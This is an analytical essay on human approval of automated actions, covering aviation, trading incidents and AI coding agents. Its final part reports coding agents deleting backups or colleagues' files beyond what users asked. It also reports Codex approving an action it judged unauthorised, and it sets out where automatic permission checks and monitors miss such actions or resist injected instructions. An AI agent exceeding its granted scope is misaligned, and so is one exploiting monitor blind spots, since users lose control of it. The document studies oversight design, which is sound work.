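MCAS and Auto GCAS can both take control of an aircraft's pitch from the pilot, but their records are very different. Auto GCAS acts only when the alternative is almost certainly a crash, checks its data for errors, and shows the pilot when a recovery is near. MCAS could act on one bad reading at any time while its flight conditions were met, and nothing in the cockpit identified it as the cause. The comparison favours automatic action where waiting is fatal and a false activation does little harm, but it gives no general reason to trust automation over pilots.

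### The failures that pilots repair

Olson attributes 65 to 85% of aircraft accidents to human error. Accident counts leave out the flights on which pilots prevented an accident, so this figure doesn't show that pilots add little or that flying would be safer without them.

Suppose that in a million flights there are three accidents, two caused by pilots and one by an equipment fault. Pilot error then accounts for two-thirds of accidents. Suppose also that 20 flights had equipment faults that would have caused a crash if the pilots had not intervened, and that the pilots prevented 19 of those crashes. Automation that made none of the pilots' errors but could not handle those faults would have 20 accidents instead of three.

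The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft to Jakarta with the same sensor fault and the same unwanted MCAS activations. They cut power to the electric trim and landed safely, with an off-duty pilot also watching from the cockpit. An accident count would not include this flight. The airline's maintenance log mentioned neither the continuous stall warning nor the procedure the crew had used, so the next crew lacked information they needed. The Indonesian investigators listed that omission among the factors that contributed to the crash.

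In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to estimate how common such repairs are. Observers on ordinary airline flights had found that crews managed an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of flights. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jet airliners made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. At the 20% rate, crews would have managed malfunctions on about 49 million flights, or roughly 157,000 for every accident involving human error.

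The ratio overstates how much pilots contribute to safety, because most malfunctions are minor, many would not have caused an accident if the crew had ignored them, and automation could handle some of them. But even if only one malfunction in 10,000 would otherwise have led to an accident, crews would have prevented about 4,900 accidents over the decade, nearly 16 times the number to which human error contributed. Nobody knows the true fraction, and the comparison depends heavily on it, so accident percentages alone cannot support removing the pilot.

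The consent experiment with 30 pilots does not contradict this, because pilots can be poor at spotting a planted error in a clearance and still be good at dealing with a failed engine or a sick passenger. An airline that wants to know what its pilots contribute would need to record the problems they solve as well as their mistakes.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Olson credits automated navigation and flight management computers with eliminating the navigator and the flight engineer from airline cockpits, which cut wages and training costs. The second pilot is the next candidate for removal.

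The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that pilotless aircraft could save the aviation industry about $35 billion a year. That figure assumes no pilots, so it overstates what airlines would gain from removing only one. It also leaves out much of what they would have to spend to maintain the same safety, such as on new cockpits, secure data links and ground staff.

Manufacturers and regulators have considered extended minimum-crew operations, in which two pilots would fly the take-off and landing, but one could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that two can always be at the controls. Using two pilots instead of three would cut an airline's pilot time on those flights by a third. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot aboard.

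The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas and published its conclusions in 2025. The researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as current two-pilot flying, at least with today's cockpits. Their concerns included a lone pilot becoming incapacitated or drowsy, the loss of one pilot's checks on the other, and toilet breaks. The resting pilot is a poor backup in an emergency, because people woken suddenly think and react slowly for some time. Takeover time would also include waking up, reaching the seat and finding out what had happened.

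The finding is that equal safety was not demonstrated, which does not prove that reduced crews would have more accidents. It is still a good reason for a regulator to refuse permission, because the airline would be asking to remove an existing protection. EASA responded by shifting its attention to "smart cockpit" technology that could first be proven with two pilots aboard. It has not authorised airlines to fly large passenger aircraft with one pilot alone during the cruise.

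Some of that technology already works in smaller aircraft. Garmin's emergency system can choose an airport and land without a pilot's help. AIN's *emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) describes its first use in a real emergency, when a twin-engined turboprop lost cabin pressure and the system landed it near Denver. The two pilots, who were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, let the system finish because they were in cloud, over mountains and in icing conditions. In February 2026, US regulators also certified the system for a small business jet, the HondaJet Elite II.

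An emergency landing system addresses pilot incapacitation, one of the main objections to flying with a single pilot. It does not replace the second pilot's other work, such as checking the first pilot's entries or noticing when the automation does something other than what the pilot intended. One successful emergency landing is also little evidence of reliability at the scale of airline travel. Olson gives an accident rate for 2001 of fewer than two per million departures, and by that standard an airline system that failed once in 100,000 flights would be several times too dangerous.

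## Evidence from financial trading

Financial markets offer precise measurements of what a slow decision costs, because traders compete with computers that respond in millionths of a second. Pilots, by comparison, usually have seconds or minutes to respond when an aircraft's automation goes wrong. A trading firm can also measure the cost of fast mistakes by adding up its losses on every trade it did not intend.

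### People against software agents

In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM reported the first laboratory market in which people and software agents traded with each other. The market used the same system as most stock exchanges. Buyers and sellers post bids and offers at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid and an offer match.

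*Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011), a review for the UK government, describes the design of the six sessions. Each session had equal numbers of people and agents, and all the agents in a session followed the same strategy. Each trader had private limit prices, such as the most a buyer could pay for a unit without losing money, and earned the difference between the limit and the price of the trade. Agents running at full speed would have left people little chance to trade, so the researchers made the agents pause between actions. In five sessions the pause lasted about a second but ended early whenever any trader posted a new price or traded. In the sixth it lasted about five seconds and ended early only after a trade.

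The agents did better in every session. They earned 10,381 points on average, 41% more than the people, who earned 7,358. Some of that gap arose because the agents' orders offered more profit to begin with, so the researchers also compared each side's profit with what it would have earned if every trade had taken place at the market's theoretical equilibrium price. On this measure the agents scored 102.6% and the people 87.6%. The agents could exceed 100% because they sometimes bought below the equilibrium price or sold above it, at the other trader's expense.

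Speed was only one possible reason for the agents' success, since they also calculated their prices consistently. De Luca and Cliff repeated the experiment a decade later and again found the agents ahead. But *Why Robots Failed* describes another experiment in a more realistic market, where traders kept receiving new orders. People outperformed the agents in that market, though by a smaller margin. All these agents were simple programs by today's standards, so the mixed results are poor evidence of which side would win now.

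Participants in these experiments traded for themselves rather than approving an agent's trades. To estimate what approval would cost, one has to compare the time a person needs with the time a trading opportunity lasts.

### How long an opportunity lasts

*Research Spotlight*, published by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, summarises a study by Budish, Cramton and Shim of one such opportunity. They compared two securities that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The E-mini is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and SPY is the ticker of a fund whose shares trade on the stock market. When the E-mini's price rises, SPY's price should rise as well. Until it does, a trader can buy SPY, sell the E-mini and profit from the gap.

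The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each gap stayed about the same, but faster trading reduced the number of traders who could act in time to earn it.

| Event | Duration |
|---|---|
| A person presses a button after seeing a signal they expect | About 250 milliseconds |
| Median price gap between the E-mini and SPY, 2005 | 97 milliseconds |
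| Median price gap between the E-mini and SPY, 2011 | 7 milliseconds |
| The winner's most common lead in a race to trade in London, 2015 | 0.005 to 0.01 milliseconds |

Even in 2005, the typical gap closed before a person could have pressed a button, let alone checked whether the trade was sensible. In 2011, a 30-second review would have lasted more than 4,000 times as long as the typical gap.

The London figure comes from *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Suppose a firm offers shares at £10.00 and public news then makes them worth £10.01. Other firms try to buy at the outdated price while the first firm tries to cancel its offer, and the exchange processes whichever message it receives first. Ordinary market data record only the winner. Aquilina and colleagues obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including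 failed attempts to buy or cancel, which also show who lost and by how much.

Shares in each of the 100 largest UK companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. These races made up about 22% of trading volume in the shares. Winning was worth about £2 on average, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimated from these results that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. That total is less certain than the London figures because it extends results from one country in 2015 to the rest of the world.

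Delay makes human approval of these trades useless, because the opportunity has gone by the time the approver has read the request. A firm could afford the labour, since a 30-second review at £30 an hour costs 25p, much less than the £2 at stake. Requiring a person to approve each cancellation would also expose a firm to losses on its standing offers, because faster firms would buy at the old price first.

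These costs apply to trades that depend on reacting first. A pension fund that has spent a month deciding to buy shares loses little if a manager takes another minute to approve the purchase. The fund can then hand the order to an algorithm, which divides it into small pieces and chooses when to send each one.

### Who gained from the speed

Aquilina and colleagues cite research showing that the move to electronic markets clearly cut the cost of trading for investors. Most of the decline appears to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the fastest firms began competing over microseconds (millionths of a second). Automation also changed much more than speed, so removing slow human decisions cannot account for all the savings.

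A small group of firms gained most from the later races. Six firms won 82% of the London races and also lost 87% of them, since several of the six usually competed in the same race. They did about 80% of the buying and selling at outdated prices but had posted only 42% of those prices, so other market participants bore much of the cost.

Firms that post prices recover these losses by offering slightly worse prices to everybody. Aquilina and colleagues put the resulting cost at about half a basis point, or 0.005% of the value traded. On a £10,000 trade, this is roughly 50p out of a total trading cost of just over £3. They estimate that removing the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. Exchanges could remove them with the auctions and short delays covered under "Whether competition forces out human approval". Investors can be better off with electronic trading than with the human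 markets of the early 1990s and still pay for a speed race that brings little benefit.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software traded by mistake for 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the findings. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying them.

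The fault was in a program that took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It developed in four steps:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of this program called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new software to one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.
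4. On 1 August, orders carrying the signal reached that server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted.

Before the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent 97 emails to a group of employees, starting at 8:01. The emails named the program and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees did not generally read them. Anyone who had understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before it cost Knight any money.

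Once the market opened, Knight's program turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

Senior employees at Knight saw a large volume of shares building up in one account when the market opened. But their monitoring screen raised no automatic alarms and did not show each account's limit, so they had to know it already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. It could not stop orders, because Knight had not connected it to the trading program.

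Knight's account had a limit of $2 million. Its unwanted holdings grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so at a steady pace they would have passed the limit within about a second. An automatic block could have stopped the trading at that point. Without one, enforcing the limit depended on somebody remembering it, recognising the breach and finding a way to shut the program down.

Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made the problem worse, because new orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

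Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading, although the final amount also depended on the prices it got when it disposed of the shares. At that rate, a supervisor will usually lose less by stopping the program before investigating. Stopping would have delayed customers' orders and cost Knight some business, but not $10 million a minute. Employees may still hesitate to halt a major system when they do not know what is wrong. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

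Knight had missed an earlier chance to prepare. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an algorithm helped to disrupt the market even though it followed its instructions, unlike the program at Knight, which did something its owners had not intended. US share prices fell sharply within minutes that afternoon and then recovered most of the loss.

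A fund manager had set an algorithm to sell a large number of E-mini contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a rule can sell faster in a falling market. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves and volume rose to 30,000, it would try to sell 2,700, even if no new investors wanted to buy.

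High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and in large volumes, absorbed the selling for about nine minutes and then began to sell too. The extra volume made the algorithm sell faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of E-mini trading records, found that the fast traders traded in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days, so they did not necessarily cause it. The study points instead to a brief but large imbalance between investors who wanted to sell and investors who wanted to buy. A person supervising the selling algorithm could have paused it or set a minimum price, but whoever chose to sell regardless of price had decided before the first trade to go without a minimum.

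At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading on its Chicago exchange for five seconds. Many investors leave "stop-loss" orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. A fall can trigger these orders, and their selling can then push the price low enough to trigger more. IFM's *Flash Crash* (2011) explains that the safeguard is meant to prevent this chain reaction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades.

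The E-mini hit its low for the day just as the pause began. Prices then steadied and rose even though the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on that seller stopping.

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing in the orders that led to the recovery. CME Group owns the exchange, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also pointed out in testimony that the futures stopped falling when the pause began, while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply. Buyers might have returned to the futures market then anyway, and one event is not enough to establish that the pause brought them back.

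The five-second pause gave people time to press a button but not to find out why the US stock market was collapsing, so software probably sent many of the new orders. The pause could still have helped by letting buy orders collect before trading resumed. An exchange needs a longer halt if it wants people to reconsider their decisions.

### A trader clicks through 711 warnings

At Knight and in the flash crash, trades went ahead without a person approving each one. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business had to approve an order twice before the system would send it. The trader approved it both times, although the order was more than 7,000 times too large.

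The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a single package. The order screen had separate fields for the package's value and the number of units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

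The trader checked the result, but a missing data feed made the wrong order look right. One field on the screen should have shown the number of units multiplied by their price. Without the feed, the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, so he or she continued. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

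A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of them were "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were "soft" ones, which a trader could. The box mixed the two types. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. At two seconds a line, reading the whole list would have taken nearly 24 minutes.

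The warning about the total size of the package might have exposed the error, but it also lacked the data it needed and gave no figure. A final confirmation box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The automatic controls were much more effective than the trader's two approvals.

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
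| Order entry | 58 | $248 billion | Limits on the size of each order, which the trader could not override |
| Transfer to the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion | Missing data and markets closed for a holiday |
| Trading | 242 | $163 billion | Automatic suspensions after selling had begun |

Together they stopped about 94% of the order by value. The rest, about $25 billion, stayed active until the trader cancelled it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. A European share index had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

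The trading algorithm also worked slowly, which limited the damage and gave the trader time to notice a problem. It was supposed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so in 14 minutes it had completed only a small part of them. At 9:07, about 11 minutes after placing the order, the trader saw a large and growing negative position on a separate risk screen, where the position should have been positive. Finding the error and cancelling the order took another three and a half minutes and several attempts.

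Citigroup also had two teams monitoring trades, and neither alerted the trader. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed its duties to another desk. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. Its staff noticed the falling market, and phoned other trading desks and searched news services for the cause, but did not connect it to their own firm. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 notices of suspended orders. That team emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

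Citigroup could have prevented the incident with a limit it already used elsewhere. Its New York desk had automatically blocked oversized packages of shares since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added the block in London 11 days after the incident. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million.

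The trader was in the loop by the causal test, but was also the only person asked to approve their own mistake, using screens that showed a misleading total and a long list of warnings. The PRA observed that traders could easily click through the warnings. A second approver might have caught the error, but only with access to the correct total. The incident is stronger evidence against badly designed approval steps than against approval in general.

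### Limits that machines enforce

Markets now rely on people to set limits in advance on how much a system may trade and at what prices, and on software to check each order against those limits before sending it. This is what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control.

US regulators made such limits compulsory with Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. As the SEC describes it, a broker with access to an exchange must have controls designed to prevent three kinds of order:

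- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders whose price or size suggests a mistake
- orders that appear to duplicate earlier ones

The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

A computer can make these checks without the delay of human approval. It can compare an order's price with the current market price, add the order's value to the broker's existing exposure, and reject the order if either result is outside its limit. Knight could also have compared the orders entering its program with those leaving it. This would have shown 212 orders going in and millions coming out, and would have required no knowledge of Power Peg.

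The rule already applied to Knight when its software failed, but people can approve a set of limits as carelessly as they approve a trade. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and concluded that they were sufficient, without considering what would happen if the order-splitting program malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, although the rule required a statement that its controls did comply. The chief executive did not notice the error, and eight senior employees had signed supporting documents containing a similar one.

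Limits can also become outdated. Citigroup's trading algorithm suspended sales of a share once its price moved by a set percentage. When the pandemic made markets volatile in March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% so that normal price movements would not interrupt trading. Nobody reviewed it again until after the May 2022 incident. The FCA found that the original setting would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

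Even a well-maintained limit leaves some errors for people to catch. A $4 billion limit would have stopped the $444 billion package, but not a mistaken order for $3.9 billion, which is still 67 times what the trader wanted to sell. A lower limit would catch more errors but block more legitimate trades. Firms can instead suspend doubtful orders and let a person decide whether to release them, a power Citigroup's monitoring team had. The person is then in the loop for those few orders, while the rest go ahead at full speed.

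European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 require a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately, a power known as a kill switch. The firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. After an algorithm has repeated its strategy a set number of times, the trading system must also disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. If the employee is slow to respond, the firm loses business, but the error does not grow.

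How much loss a kill switch prevents still depends on takeover time. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-second delay before an alert would cost about $850,000, and ten minutes spent discussing whether to press the switch would cost another $100 million. An automatic limit avoids the second loss if somebody has set it correctly.

Exchanges also halt trading for everyone, which helps even when one firm's own controls have failed. The month after the flash crash, the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The Chicago exchange still pauses trading automatically when prices move too far too quickly, as Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) explains. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 halts the whole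 US stock market for 15 minutes, long enough for people to read the news, talk to colleagues and change their instructions.

These market-wide halts were triggered in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group, an industry group that reviewed them afterwards, concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, nobody can observe how prices would have moved on those days without the halts.

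Regulators have so far mostly fitted AI agents into this system. In December 2024, staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission reminded firms that their existing obligations apply whether or not they use AI. A year later FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, warned about agents acting without human validation and approval. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop and how to track and restrict agents' actions. This advice leaves firms to decide which trades need approval. A limit on order size works the same way whether the order comes from a simple rule or a language model, but it is less useful against an agent that makes many small, individually reasonable trades for a bad reason.

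### When the New York trading floor closed

The case for automatic trading with human limits would be stronger if people on the trading floor no longer contributed anything. The pandemic provided an unusual test of this. Computers did most of the trading on the New York Stock Exchange, but human traders still worked on its floor until 23 March 2020, when the exchange closed the floor and continued electronically.

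Prices were unstable everywhere that month, so simply comparing trading before and after the closure would be misleading. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Rösch compared the changes in affected shares with those in shares that did not depend on the floor. The affected shares became more expensive to trade, and their prices moved further from their estimated true values. The researchers also studied two partial reopenings of the floor. They concluded that people who meet in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack.

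The comparison controls for the general effects of the pandemic, but not for any effects that fell more heavily on shares traded through the floor. It also measures the effect of losing experienced traders who were already part of the market, so it does not show that adding human approval to electronic trades would improve them. The floor traders could contribute what they knew without holding up every order. The finding resembles those for bail judges and radiologists, who were most useful when they had relevant information that the machine did not.

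## Evidence from AI coding agents

A coding agent writes software for a developer, and while it works it runs commands that can delete files, install programs or send data to other computers. The developer has to check these actions as well as the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an action's effects may never appear in the finished code. For example, if an agent deletes a backup while fixing a bug, the repaired program will look fine.

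Coding agents can record every approval and refusal, so they provide unusually detailed data on how people approve actions. Much of this data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and has a commercial interest in the results.

### From permission prompts to an automatic check

Under its original settings, Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This kept the user in the loop for each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Users who tired of them could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, but then had to configure each new capability the agent needed. They could also turn off the prompts and let the agent act unchecked.

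Auto mode puts a second AI model in the approver's place. It works in four steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later in the project's version history.
2. The checking model examines everything else, including most shell commands. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
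3. If the quick answer is to block, the model reasons through the case and makes a final decision.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It does not receive the results of earlier commands either. This protects it from malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file, but it may not have the information to determine whose file a command will delete.

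In an early test, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The quick first answer alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

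In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan. By the causal test, a user who watches an agent in auto mode is on the loop for most of its actions, and one who leaves it unattended is out of the loop.

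### One dangerous command among the prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment Anthropic used to compare the automatic check with people before changing the default. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

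The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check stopped 89% of them. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, so readers can calculate the share of commands caught by both, by only one, and by neither.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
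| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that got past the automatic check, the testers stopped six, or about 5%. Using both the check and the testers would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and somebody would still have had to answer all the prompts.

The testers also got worse as they went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw the dangerous command earlier. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the poor result, and rest breaks alone would not have made them good approvers.

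The testers were not working in their own code, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have assumed that a study would not let them do any damage. Developers protecting their own work might well do better, but they would have to do more than six times better to match the automatic check. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, which suits a model built to recognise dangerous commands. Because the comparison covers only those commands, it does not show how many harmless ones the testers or the automatic check would have stopped.

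### How users avoid the prompts

By the August study, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. In June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written a standing rule to allow certain shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

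Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reading the information in prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or too much detail. A company would therefore be wrong to treat their frequent approvals as a sign of trust or satisfaction.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to decide (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file. Reading the prompt more carefully would not help, because it doesn't show what that code will do.

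Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, but only 3% of individual actions. A plan sets out the whole approach in ordinary language and comes up once, so the user has the time and information to object. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a research system that replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision about the plan. The commercial agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code.

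The 39% refusal rate doesn't measure how often users caught dangerous plans, because they may also reject a safe plan when they prefer another method. A plan is also unlikely to mention a dangerous command that the agent only generates later. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents doing more than they had asked while staying within the permissions they had granted. Approving plans probably gives users more influence over what an agent builds, but something still has to check its actions.

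### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

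Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in how risky their work was. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, reversing the ranking. The field data agree with the experiment but would be weak evidence without it.

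Auto mode should also raise output, since the agent no longer waits for somebody to answer. Among business customers, auto mode users completed about 25% more pull requests than non-users. But Anthropic did not assign the mode at random, and developers who were already producing more may have adopted it sooner, so the 25% is a poor estimate of what an average team would gain.

### When the request leaves its limits unstated

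An automatic check does much worse when an action's danger depends on something the user never said. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of out-of-scope actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because more than a third of the agent's changes were file edits that the check does not examine.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request does not say so. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files as well, and the permission check approves this.

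The three products' checks missed between 54% and 93% of such actions and were not significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one. In 132 of 143 cases, the action broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the products recheck the same recorded actions.

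| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request | Out-of-scope actions missed: rules added | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and wrongful blocks both fell, which could not have happened if the check had only become stricter or more lenient. When the researchers substituted a stronger checking model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because that model refused to complete the second-stage check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

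Clear rules did not remove every mistake. Some commands identify a job only by number, so a check that cannot see earlier results cannot determine who owns the job. In a separate test that used a common checking procedure, even with the rules stated, the check missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without those results and 4% with them. Anthropic had hidden the results to protect the check from malicious text, and the missed cancellations are one drawback of that protection. Codex, by contrast, sometimes identified an action as unauthorised by the user but approved it anyway because the damage seemed limited.

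The rules helped most when they were in the request, before any check took place. When the agents repeated all the tasks this way, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This anticipatory control spared the user from catching the mistakes. However, the researchers took the rules from the answer key. Real users would have to think of the relevant limits themselves and keep them up to date.

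These results are consistent with the 89% catch rate in the August test. Anyone who reads a command that wipes a disk can see that it is dangerous, but deleting old files is harmless unless they belong to somebody else. Like the best bail judges, a user who knows which files belong to a colleague has information that the checking model lacks. That user could stop the deletion if the prompt showed whose files they were. Neither test of ambiguous tasks included human approvers, so how often users would do this is unknown.

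Attackers can also try to mislead the agent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex's equivalent mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against recent Claude models without auto mode, so this test is better evidence about the models than about the value of the check.

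### Experienced users watch instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent still asked permission by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, or from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control.

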